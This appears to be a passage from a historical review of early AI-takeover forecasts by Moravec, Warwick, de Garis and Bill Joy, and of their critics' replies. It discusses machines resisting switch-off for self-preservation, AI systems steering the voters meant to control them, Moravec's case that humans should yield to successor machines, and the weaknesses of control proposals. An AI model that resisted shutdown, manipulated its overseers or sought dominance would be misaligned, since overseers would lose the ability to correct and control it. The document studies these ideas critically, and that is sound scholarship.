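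Moravec liked this route because it needed no great insight. Evolution had reached human intelligence by small steps, each of which produced an animal that could survive, so he thought engineers could do the same with commercially useful robots. But the robots had to sell, and in 2000, by his own count, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were at work in the world. The companies that made them were struggling or had closed. Customers sent back robots that fell down the stairs after a month of perfect service. Small robot vacuum cleaners, which he had described well in 1999, were on sale within a few years, but a person-sized robot that could do almost any simple chore did not arrive by 2010. The abilities in the fourth row came early, as programs that reason and write became common before general-purpose household robots did. These programs mostly run in data centres, on far more hardware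 than $1,000 buys.

### Why people would lose the competition

Moravec drew on economics and natural history to argue that faster computers would lead to robots displacing people. In *Robot*, he compared people with the marsupials of South America, in a passage that Bill Joy quoted in his own warning of 2000. When the sea still separated the two American continents, South America had pouched mammals that included counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus of Panama rose, and placental mammals came south. They had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing. According to Moravec, they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

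The exchange of species actually took much longer than that, and opossums survived and spread north as far as Canada. Still, the comparison shows that a species can die out without anyone wishing it harm, because a competitor needs only a small advantage in using the same resources to displace it.

Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would displace people as placental mammals displaced marsupials. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push up the price of all three. Suppose a robot can do a clerk's job for $1,000 a year, and a robot company can earn $5,000 a year from the land that grows the clerk's food. No employer would pay a human clerk much more than $1,000. A farmer would have to match the $5,000 in rent to keep the land, so the clerk could no longer afford the food grown there.

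Economists often reply, correctly, that people can always find something to trade, even with a partner who is better at everything. But what they earn may be less than the cost of food. A better objection is that Moravec's argument leaves out ownership. He noted in 1993 that stockholders would go on collecting dividends from a factory with no workers. People who owned robot companies could pay the higher prices, at least until other companies outcompeted theirs, so the immediate danger is to people who have only their labour to sell.

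### Taxes and built-in laws

Moravec thought society could intervene in the market. He proposed that governments tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension by gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and he expected "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy the role.

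Taxes work only if the companies obey the law, so Moravec wanted to build the law into them. Powerful reasoning programs would plan what a company did, but much simpler modules, in effect its utility function, would decide which outcomes were desirable. Voters could require those modules to contain all of corporate law, including human rights. Law-abiding companies would band together against any that broke the law, and antitrust clauses would split up companies that grew too large.

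The proposal is an unusually early attempt to control machines cleverer than their owners, and Moravec saw some of its weaknesses. He expected companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so people would need a period of tuning to get the intended meaning across. This is Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose, and tuning is a risky answer if the machines can do serious damage before anyone finishes. Moravec suggested police and antitrust rules to deal with companies that broke the first set of rules, but Platt said the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, adding that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

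Moravec also wrote that, to sell their products, the companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers are the same voters who are supposed to write the companies' laws, and Moravec did not say how they could remain in charge of machines that could steer them so easily.

Even if the system worked on Earth, Moravec did not expect it to last. He wrote in *Robot* that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" (quoted in Fehlinger, 2001, *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*). Taxes and the need for dangerous experiments would drive research divisions into space, where some would lose their parent companies and no longer be bound by human law. People who wanted to become more than human would also have to leave Earth, giving up their pensions and legal protection. Moravec called both groups Exes.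 They would redesign themselves as they liked, and any that fell behind would probably be "eaten", which he thought might also be the usual fate of people who stayed on Earth too long.

### Why he did not mind

Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long once these machines turned their attention to Earth, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless". He refused to call it a demise. In his view, robots would be the next generation of the human family, and nobody thinks of children as the extinction of their parents. In 2000 he wrote that people should give these "mind children" every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

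Moravec thought that an ice age, a comet or an incurable disease would eventually destroy a species confined to one planet and one kind of body, so machines were the best chance for anything human to survive. He also thought that nobody could stop the machines, and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. He believed people could become machines too. *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a new body. Moravec was also a little bored with humanity as it was, and asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

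Moravec's comparison of the machines to children depends on their inheriting human values. The Futurist (1999) quoted him as saying that they would "share our goals and values". He expected the Exes to stay fairly decent, because immortals who cheat acquire a bad reputation. But he also made Darwinian selection the "final arbiter" of what they became. If so, they will keep human values only where those values help them compete, which gives people some reason to worry. His argument from survival has a similar gap, because machines that survive a comet preserve humanity only if they count as human in some sense that matters.

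### What the critics disputed

McCarthy read the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended it. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he wrote that the book would "stretch many people's imaginations" and that he found some of its ideas convincing and others not. He complained that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers involved "wishful thinking" that Moravec did not sufficiently admit. He called the forecasts of computer power dull, "though not inaccurate". Otherwise he mostly asked for corrections, such as fuller references and the correct spelling of von Neumann. He did not object to the idea that robots would replace people, or show any alarm at it.

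The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose was much more hostile. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, he objected that Moravec took for granted that thinking is computation. Penrose believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes no computer can imitate, so computers would never truly understand anything and would remain subservient. He found the robot surgeon "horrific" and suspected that the patient's awareness would fade without the patient noticing. He also thought scientists knew too little about the brain to put much weight on an estimate based on the retina. In his view, Moravec had mixed science with science fiction without telling readers which was which.

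Yet Penrose granted that if the mind is a computation, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", and computers would in the end become humanity's masters. He also considered the philosopher John Searle's view that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does without being conscious. On that view, Penrose wrote, unconscious robots could still take over, perhaps within Moravec's forty years. Machines therefore don't need inner lives to displace people, but whether they have them matters a great deal to whether anyone should welcome the outcome. Moravec's talk of robots as children is hard to defend if the robots feel nothing.

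According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum attacked Moravec's attitude and said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vernor Vinge praised Moravec, saying that he "puts the rest of the technological optimists to shame".

*Robot* drew more practical objections. The journalist Jim Holt accepted that the shortage of computing power might be temporary, but thought software was a much bigger obstacle. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* (1998), he pointed out that programs still had no common sense, and joked that the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. He also asked who would pay for a robot that could do everything a person can, when unskilled labour already produces people cheaply. Moravec meant his $1,000 brain to answer that question, and it does if the rest of the robot is cheap too.

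James Case, a consultant who reviewed the book for the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, came closest to accepting the argument about competition. In *Progress in Robotics*, Case (2000) saw little in the history of AI to support the idea that robots would inherit the Earth, and he found the chapters on exotic materials hard to connect with robots. But he agreed that most workers would probably become "unemployable at any wage" within forty years, and he thought Moravec was among the very few to have noticed. Moravec expected robots to start with the lowest-paid jobs and work upwards, but Case saw computers taking the work of middle managers and skilled production workers first, leaving jobs that were too complex to automate or not worth the cost of a machine.

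## How were Kevin Warwick's and Hugo de Garis's warnings received?

Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis made harsher forecasts than Hans Moravec, who expected robots to displace people by outcompeting them. Warwick expected machines to enslave people, and de Garis expected people to kill one another by the billion over whether to build advanced AI. Most colleagues who replied in print thought the two men were wrong, and some thought they were showmen. A few took the warnings seriously enough to explain where the arguments failed.

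### Warwick's argument

Warwick, of the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* on 6 March 1997 and summarised it the next day in a university newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that people must owe their dominant position to intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. Machines would become more intelligent than people, he wrote, because they have advantages over brains, such as the ability to spread decisions over a network. He predicted that people would then lose their dominant position and face "a life of slavery, with human farms".

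*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, reported that in the book's worst case, machines would use people as people have used farm animals and might hunt them for sport. Warwick wanted an international treaty to stop such machines from spreading.

Warwick also explained why people might not be able to switch the machines off. Suppose two countries have automatic defence systems that can fire without a human order. If one country switches its system off, it becomes vulnerable to the other. Warwick thought the Internet would be just as hard to switch off, because people depend on it too much. Norbert Wiener had worried about an operator who notices a fault too late. Warwick added the case of an operator who notices in time but cannot act because switching the machine off would do too much harm.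 His argument does not depend on the machine having goals of its own.

Warwick's predicted dates varied. His book's publisher wrote in its description that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, which was much too soon. Warwick was more careful in a statement to The Independent. He expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within fifty years, and that forecast has held up well.

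### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Warwick's main inference has a gap. People used their intelligence to take over the planet, but they already wanted food, land and safety, and intelligence only helped them get these things. Warwick also gave an example that counts against him, in which great intelligence is not enough to win. He wrote that if a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power were born, people could probably drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly.

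Whitby and Oliver (2000) wrote the most careful reply. They granted that robots might one day tyrannise people, but thought this neither inevitable nor probable. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, the central part of their paper, they argued that the cleverest people do not rule human societies, so intelligence cannot be sufficient for power. They also asked why robots would bother to take over, and suspected that writers who assumed robots would want to were projecting human motives onto machines.

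Their point about power is weaker than their point about motives, because human politics is a poor guide to what would happen if machines were far cleverer than anyone. Differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no say in what people do with their forests.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the point about motives again in 2015, complaining that such forecasts project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Shermer, 2017). He thought AI could just as well develop to solve problems without any wish to dominate.

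Warwick did give a reason besides intelligence why machines might take over, though his critics tended to overlook it. Whitby and Oliver wrote that he cited only intelligence, but Andrew found a second factor in the same edition of the book. The threat would come from machines that had a goal of self-preservation, either because someone gave it to them or because they evolved it. Andrew thought that weapons such as cruise missiles were especially likely to have this goal built in. If machines vary and copy themselves, those that resist being switched off will also tend to last longer. Steve Omohundro later argued that a machine doesn't need to be given this goal or to evolve it, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay running. But a machine with a goal of self-preservation doesn't necessarily have a goal of taking over. It might survive by being useful, and would come into conflict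 with people only if they tried to switch it off or needed the same resources.

Andrew also objected that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. He thought a takeover was less likely than Warwick's comparison of a machine with a lone brain suggested, because rebel machines would face people working together with loyal machines. Two physiologists, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, made much the same point in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000. This is a good objection if some of the most capable machines are loyal, but people would first have to know how to make them loyal.

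Mark Bishop, who had worked with Warwick at Reading, rejected the forecast in 1997 and still rejected it after Stephen Hawking made a similar one in December 2014. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop argued that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and that a robot would try to subjugate people only if an engineer programmed it to, because it could not form its own goals. His argument resembles Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener and has the same weakness, since machines can do harm while pursuing goals that people gave them.

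Bishop gave the example of two pricing programs on Amazon that kept raising their prices in response to each other in 2011, until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. He feared that automatic weapons could escalate a border incident in the same way, and called this danger "Artificial Stupidity".

### What the Reading robots showed

Warwick offered his own robots as evidence. His department built several generations of small wheeled robots called the Seven Dwarfs. According to Andrew, they avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one and learned to move around better. Later versions could send one another simple messages and improve through a process modelled on evolution.

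The American publisher's description of *March of the Machines* made Warwick's robots sound far more impressive than they were. According to the description, they talked in their own language, taught each other lessons and behaved "as they wish with regard to human beings". But a robot that drives to a charger when its battery runs low is doing what an engineer designed it to do, and it has no view of human beings. The robots did show that simple machines can learn and act without step-by-step instructions, but not how quickly such abilities would grow or whether a cleverer robot would turn on its makers.

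Andrew was kinder about Warwick's robots, the Dwarfs. He thought engineers learn things from real robots that they miss in simulations, where it is easy to assume the world is tidier than it is. Like Warwick, he accepted that there was "an enormous gulf" between the Dwarfs and any machine that could challenge people.

Other reviewers thought that Warwick read too much into machines. In the *New Statesman* of 25 April 1997, John Durant cited Warwick's claim that Deep Blue had let Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game who was better. Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant this. He himself saw machines as tools, writing that "we use the machines; they don't use us". He also wondered why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis. In *New Scientist* two weeks later, Don Braben complained that Warwick had never clearly defined intelligence.

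### De Garis's artificial brains

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had trained in theoretical physics, started his brain-building project at the ATR laboratories in Japan in 1993. He wanted to make a network of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Nobody knew how to design one, so he planned to evolve it in small pieces.

De Garis used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The computer starts with many random strings of bits, each a recipe for growing a small neural network. It grows the networks, tests each one on a chosen task and keeps the recipes that did best. It then mixes and alters these to make the next generation, and repeats this hundreds of times. De Garis ran the algorithm on chips whose circuits software can rewire, an approach called evolvable hardware. According to an article in Times Higher Education, his machine could evolve a module of more than 1,000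 neurons in about a second. A human designer would then specify how to connect 64,000 modules into a brain.

By 2001 the target had fallen to 75 million neurons. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, planned to use these to control a robot kitten. The machine could evolve all 64,000 modules in about 18 hours, at one second each. But a person had to decide what each module should do. If each decision took ten minutes, one engineer would need more than five years, and nobody knew how to divide a kitten's behaviour into 64,000 small tasks.

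The project never produced a working controller for the robot. The encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis*, on Knowledge (XXG), lists some tasks the group's networks did learn in simulation, such as producing a regular pattern of 0s and 1s and telling horizontal lines from random noise. De Garis and his colleagues had argued that earlier neural networks failed to behave intelligently because they were too small. A critic quoted in the article denied that size was the problem. Much larger networks have since shown that de Garis was partly right about size, but engineers train them on data rather than evolving them module by module.

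De Garis's hardware gave little support to his forecasts. He predicted in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) that machines cleverer than people would become the main issue in world politics. He wrote that paper in May 1989, four years before the project began.

### The artilect war

De Garis called a godlike machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". In a book draft, *The Artilect War* (2001), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution. "Terrans" would oppose building them because an artilect might kill people as readily as people swat mosquitoes.

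His case for the power of these machines was a calculation about hardware, which he gave in a 2008 paper also called *The Artilect War*. He estimated that the brain has $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ connections each, and that each connection signals up to 10 times a second:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{4} \times 10 = 10^{16} \text{ bits per second}$$

De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A hand-held object made of such atoms could process about $10^{40}$ bits per second, or $10^{24}$ times as many as a brain. Memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit, so the date was wrong. Some colleagues accused him of equating computing power with intelligence. He replied that nature builds intelligent brains out of molecules, so scientists would eventually learn to do it too. This reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that intelligent machines are impossible,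 but it doesn't show that a machine with $10^{24}$ times the computing power of a brain would be $10^{24}$ times as intelligent, or what that would mean.

The war would follow from the Terrans' belief that killing a few million Cosmists was justified to save billions of people. The Terrans would also have to strike before any artilect existed, since afterwards they would lose. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. Some people hoped to avoid the conflict by adding computers to their own brains, but de Garis thought this would work only if everyone did it at the same rate. Otherwise the Terrans would regard these "Cyborgs" as artilects in disguise.

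De Garis predicted billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. It showed 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. The arithmetic works. If deaths rose from 1 million in about 1810 to 75 million in about 1942, they doubled every 21 years, and a war in 2090 would kill

$$75 \text{ million} \times 2^{148/21.2} \approx 9.5 \text{ billion}$$

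The trend depends on which wars de Garis chose. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, half a century before the First World War, and including it would flatten much of the curve. No war since 1945 has come close to the toll of the Second World War. The graph also has nothing to do with artilects, since de Garis applied its figure to any major war late in the century. At most, it suggests how bad such a war would be, and it gives no reason to expect one.

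De Garis also gave inconsistent figures for political deaths in the twentieth century, 200 million in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) and 300 million in the 2008 paper.

De Garis's better evidence that people would divide came from his lectures, where he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the vote was usually close to even. However, people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical, and voting for a cause doesn't show that someone would kill for it. De Garis compared the coming dispute to the one between capitalism and communism. The two superpowers in that dispute had every reason to strike first that he gives the Terrans, yet they never fought each other directly. A Terran leader who believed the gigadeath forecast would also have much less reason to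 start the war, because it would kill most of the people it was meant to save.

De Garis did not want to stop his own work. He called himself "schizophrenic" about it, a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He thought that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy". But he also wrote that his second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and that being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. He justified continuing by arguing that dangerous machines were decades away and that robots would do much good before then. In the meantime, he wanted people to debate whether to build artilects, so that they could stop the Cosmists if they chose to.

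When de Garis asked him in 2000, Warwick said he was a Terran. De Garis felt "a shiver" at the answer, which reminded him of the debates before the Russian Civil War. Warwick called the artilect war a "hellish nightmare".

In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the roboticist Chris Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against forecasts like Warwick's and de Garis's, and said he was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously. He called de Garis's scenario one of several "entertaining science fiction horror stories". Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, was much more sympathetic. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he praised de Garis's "visionary scientific work" and counted him among the few scientists facing up to what technology was about to do.

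### Did the publicity put others off?

Many of the complaints about Warwick had little to do with his argument. Salon (1999) called him the futurist the British news media were most likely to quote. He had a doctor put a microchip under his skin and said this made him a cyborg. He also recommended that people keep up with machines by becoming more like them. *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, The Independent's review of his later memoir, called his work a sideshow to real science. De Garis also courted the press. He wrote that an earlier campaign for men's liberation, which got him into the media more than 150 times, had taught him how to promote an ideology.

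The sharpest attack came when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for children. Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that December on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society. He argued that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job as the chip, and that the stunt trivialised serious devices such as pacemakers. He also said most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, which was probably true, but he gave no argument that the predictions were wrong.

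Colton's article also has the clearest evidence that Warwick affected what other researchers were willing to discuss. Colton wrote that, to discourage people like Warwick, "we refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI". The committee denied wanting to silence anyone and asked for reasoned debate. But if experts refuse to discuss the long term, the public will hear about it mainly from people like Warwick.

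Some people who welcomed advanced technology also criticized Warwick. In September 2000, E. Shaun Russell wrote in *Robotics and Bad Press*, a post to a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human abilities, that Warwick's "inane stunts" threatened their cause. As late as 2014, the journalist Martin Robbins, writing in *Vice*, used Warwick's old predictions as an example of extravagant claims that had given robots a bad name.

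This is thin evidence that the two men made the subject harder for others to raise. It shows that people feared for the field's reputation and that one committee said it avoided long-term predictions, but it does not identify a researcher who kept quiet because of Warwick or de Garis. Neither man was shut out. The Christmas Lectures went ahead, and the encyclopedia article *Kevin Warwick* describes the letters that followed as generally positive. In 2008, de Garis presented his war forecast to a conference on AGI and began a four-year project in China, with a grant of 3 million yuan, to build another artificial brain. The subject had also been awkward long before either man took it up. Edward Fredkin annoyed his colleagues with it in the 1970s.

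## What did Bill Joy argue in 2000, and what did computer scientists reply?

Bill Joy was harder to dismiss as a showman than Kevin Warwick or Hugo de Garis. He had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student at Berkeley, then co-founded Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist and helped create the Java programming language. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, the April 2000 cover story of *Wired*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could drive humanity to extinction. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research in all three fields.

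Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay that March, wrote that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was not pessimistic about computers in general. *Fortune* had just published his cheerful article "Digital Wonders", which he said dealt with the industry's near future.

### What alarmed him

Joy dated his worry to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them, and Searle said this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that it understated the dangers.

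A long quotation about people losing control to machines troubled Joy most. The next page identified the writer as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning". At about the same time, he read Hans Moravec's *Robot*, with its comparison of people to South America's marsupials, and found that Moravec, a leading roboticist, largely agreed with Kaczynski about where things were heading.

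### From faster chips to a robot species

Joy's argument about robots starts with hardware. He had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical. He then expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. That is about 20 doublings, the same gap that Moravec had estimated between a personal computer and a human brain. Joy was wrong about molecular electronics, which has not replaced silicon, but silicon chips improved fast enough to make his hardware forecast, like Moravec's, roughly right.

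The next two steps are much less well supported. Joy thought that this much computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it was "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the first step. For the second, he had little more than a report that a small chain of amino acids could help to make copies of itself, which he took as a hint that self-replication might be common in nature and hard to control. That result, from amino acids in a test tube, is almost no evidence that robots could copy themselves, because they would have to mine, refine and assemble their own parts.

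Joy worried about replication because it turns a small mistake into a large one. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He also thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large factories, so an individual or a small group could cause destruction that had once required a state. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy's description fits an engineered virus better than a robot, and it partly fits the AI that engineers eventually built. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, so knowledge alone is not enough to build one, but anyone who has the finished model can copy it for almost nothing.

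Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he concluded from it that people overestimate their ability to design things. Some readers thought unreliable software was a reason to worry less. In Wired's letters pages, *Rants & Raves* (2000), Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, pointed out that nobody could yet write a word processor without bugs, and inferred that Joy's apocalypse was a very long way off. Both may be right, because poor engineering delays powerful machines and also makes them more dangerous when they arrive.

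### Drift and displacement

Joy told two stories about how people might lose out to machines, and he ran them together.

The first is Kaczynski's. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better than they do. People never choose to hand over power, and the machines do not seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski also considered what would happen if people kept control. A tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work, so it could decide whether the rest of humanity lived.

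Drift could happen even if the machines had no goals of their own and did exactly what people asked at every stage, so someone who holds the tool view can still fear it. The argument's weak point is the step from dependence to loss of control. Cities already depend on electricity so heavily that a long failure would kill many people, yet engineers still decide what the grid does. Kaczynski also had to assume that nobody would understand the machines' decisions well enough to correct them, and his only argument for this was that society would become more complex.

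The second story, displacement, is Moravec's. Robots that reproduce and improve would compete with people for matter and energy, and win. This story does need the autonomy claim, because the robots must keep pursuing their own survival or profit after people want them to stop. Joy accepted Moravec's forecast but not the consolation Moravec offered, because he thought that a person who moved into a machine would probably not remain human and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

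A ban might work against displacement, because inspectors could in principle recognise a robot that builds copies of itself. It is much harder to say what a ban against drift would cover, because every step is a useful product that somebody wants to buy.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered two alternatives before he proposed a ban. The first was to leave Earth, but most people would stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. The second was to build defences. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested a sort of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy feared it would attack the living things it was meant to protect. He thought defences against robots and engineered organisms would be about as dangerous as the threats themselves.

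Joy saw relinquishment as the only remaining option. He defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because the weapons took great effort to invent but others could then copy them easily. International treaties followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. For the new technologies, Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an ethical oath and be willing to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets.

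The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The treaty has no inspection system, and talks to add one collapsed in 2001. AI is also harder to restrict than biological weapons because companies expect to make a great deal of money from it. Joy recognised this problem and told Markoff that he doubted whether anyone could control commercial development. He also never said which research in AI or robotics should stop, so his readers could not tell how much he was asking them to give up.

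### Replies that rested on the tool view

*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in July. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a forum post, someone who had hoped to see Joy harshly criticised complained that most of them were favourable. The magazine chose which letters to print, so they don't show what the profession as a whole thought. But Joy did have admirers among computer scientists, including Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington and called the article "extraordinary".

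The fullest reply from inside the computer industry came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher who advised its Palo Alto laboratory. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that software "bots" are useful because they differ from people. Bots are good at sorting and searching data, which people do badly, but poor at anything that calls for judgement or initiative. They therefore complement people, and will not necessarily become more like people as they improve.

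This is a sensible point about the software of 2000, and it explains why a better search engine was not a step towards a rival species. But it gives no reason why developers would stop at software that complements people. Human judgement is expensive, and a company that could sell a cheap substitute would become very rich. The argument also doesn't rule out a drift into dependence, since people come to depend on machines that are good at what people do badly.

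Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or behead an enemy. He thought the good and evil lay in the users, and that the ratio of good to evil people "stays pretty constant through the ages". If he was right, and one person in ten million would commit mass murder given the means, there were about 600 such people in 2000. Joy worried that each of them would soon have something much worse than an axe. A constant ratio isn't reassuring if the damage each person can do keeps rising. It also doesn't account for accidents, or for machines that do harm while their users mean well.

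### Replies that rested on long timelines

Dertouzos made his main case in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that chips don't become smarter by running faster, any more than people become brighter by moving their arms faster. He saw no technology on the horizon that would lead to intelligent machines, and he wanted to wait for evidence that the danger was more than imagined. Jim Davies made a similar objection in a letter to *Wired*, which he reproduced in *Letters to the Editor*. He argued that much advanced AI research did not even strain existing computers, so the bottleneck was understanding intelligence.

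The computer scientists correctly pointed out that Joy hadn't explained how computing power would lead to intelligence. Robin Hanson had raised much the same objection to Moravec. Most of that objection no longer holds now that large language models exist.

Brown and Duguid also thought that robots were no threat for the foreseeable future. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, they complained that forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million", as if the steps in between would take care of themselves. Their examples were old forecasts of atomic cars and houses. They doubted that intelligent robots were close, and had "even graver doubts" about Joy's claim that it was a small step from one such robot to a robot species. They also cited a poll at an MIT conference on humanoid robots in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots "will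 eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. Because the question said "eventually", this answer goes far beyond saying that the technology is decades away, and Brown and Duguid did not report any reasons for it.

Some of their claims about machines were specific enough to check, and these were fair in 2000. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that talking machines avoided the full complexity of human language. They also thought computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills.

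By 2026 the claim about language is out of date. Chatbots talk about almost any subject in dozens of languages, and they usually understand hints and jokes. They also know far more than a small child about how everyday objects and people behave, although they still make mistakes that no child would. Learning is a mixed case. These systems acquired nearly all their abilities by learning, but from trillions of words, whereas a five-year-old has heard perhaps tens of millions. Most also learn nothing lasting after their training ends. A child is still much better than a robot at getting dressed in an untidy bedroom.

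Brown and Duguid's argument that bots complement people has held up worst. AI agents now write whole programs with little supervision, which takes the judgement and initiative they thought bots lacked. They had said that artificial life would remain a metaphor at least until it could, among other things, enter a debate, design a lab and pass a law. Programs can now debate quite well and help people design experiments and draft some laws, but they cannot pass laws.

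### Gradual change, social brakes and the case against relinquishment

Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company, gave Joy the shortest answer. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask him about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Over dinner, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is Joy's account of a private conversation, so it may omit reasons Hillis gave. Gradual change helps if people use the time to notice and correct mistakes. But Kaczynski's scenario is also gradual, and it depends on people getting used to each step.

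Brown and Duguid had a better reason to expect people to cope. Joy had written that the world was moving into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They replied that he missed the brakes because he looked only at the technology. In 1974 experts had predicted 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and costs had got in the way. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers in Europe and farmers in India objected. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote more bluntly in his letter to *Wired* that there were plenty of brakes, and that he more often wondered "where the gas pedals are".

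This is the strongest of the replies because it draws on what happened to earlier forecasts of the same kind and shows that a technology need not spread just because it is possible. However, nuclear power slowed partly because of visible accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which left almost everyone alive to react. Joy worried about technologies whose first serious accident might leave no one alive to react. The same protests and treaties also failed to stop several countries from building nuclear weapons, because their governments thought it was too dangerous to fall behind.

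Brown and Duguid called for new institutions as inventive as those of the early twentieth century, and hoped that people would prove Joy's warning false by acting on it. In 2000 they cited Thomas Malthus as a prophet who had helped to prevent the disaster he foresaw. But farmers raised their yields for reasons other than his prediction of famine, and in the later version Brown and Duguid used him mainly to show that exaggerated fears can lead to cruel policies. They did not say what an institution for controlling intelligent machines would do.

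Kurzweil disagreed with Joy only about the remedy. He wrote to defend the forecasts against Dertouzos, and *MIT Technology Review* printed his letter with a reply as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil shared Joy's fear of self-replicating technologies and added that a machine "does not need to be at human levels to be dangerous", citing computer viruses. But he thought that giving up a field as broad as nanotechnology was impossible, because it was the end point of many separate efforts to make things smaller. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He preferred professional guidelines, regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

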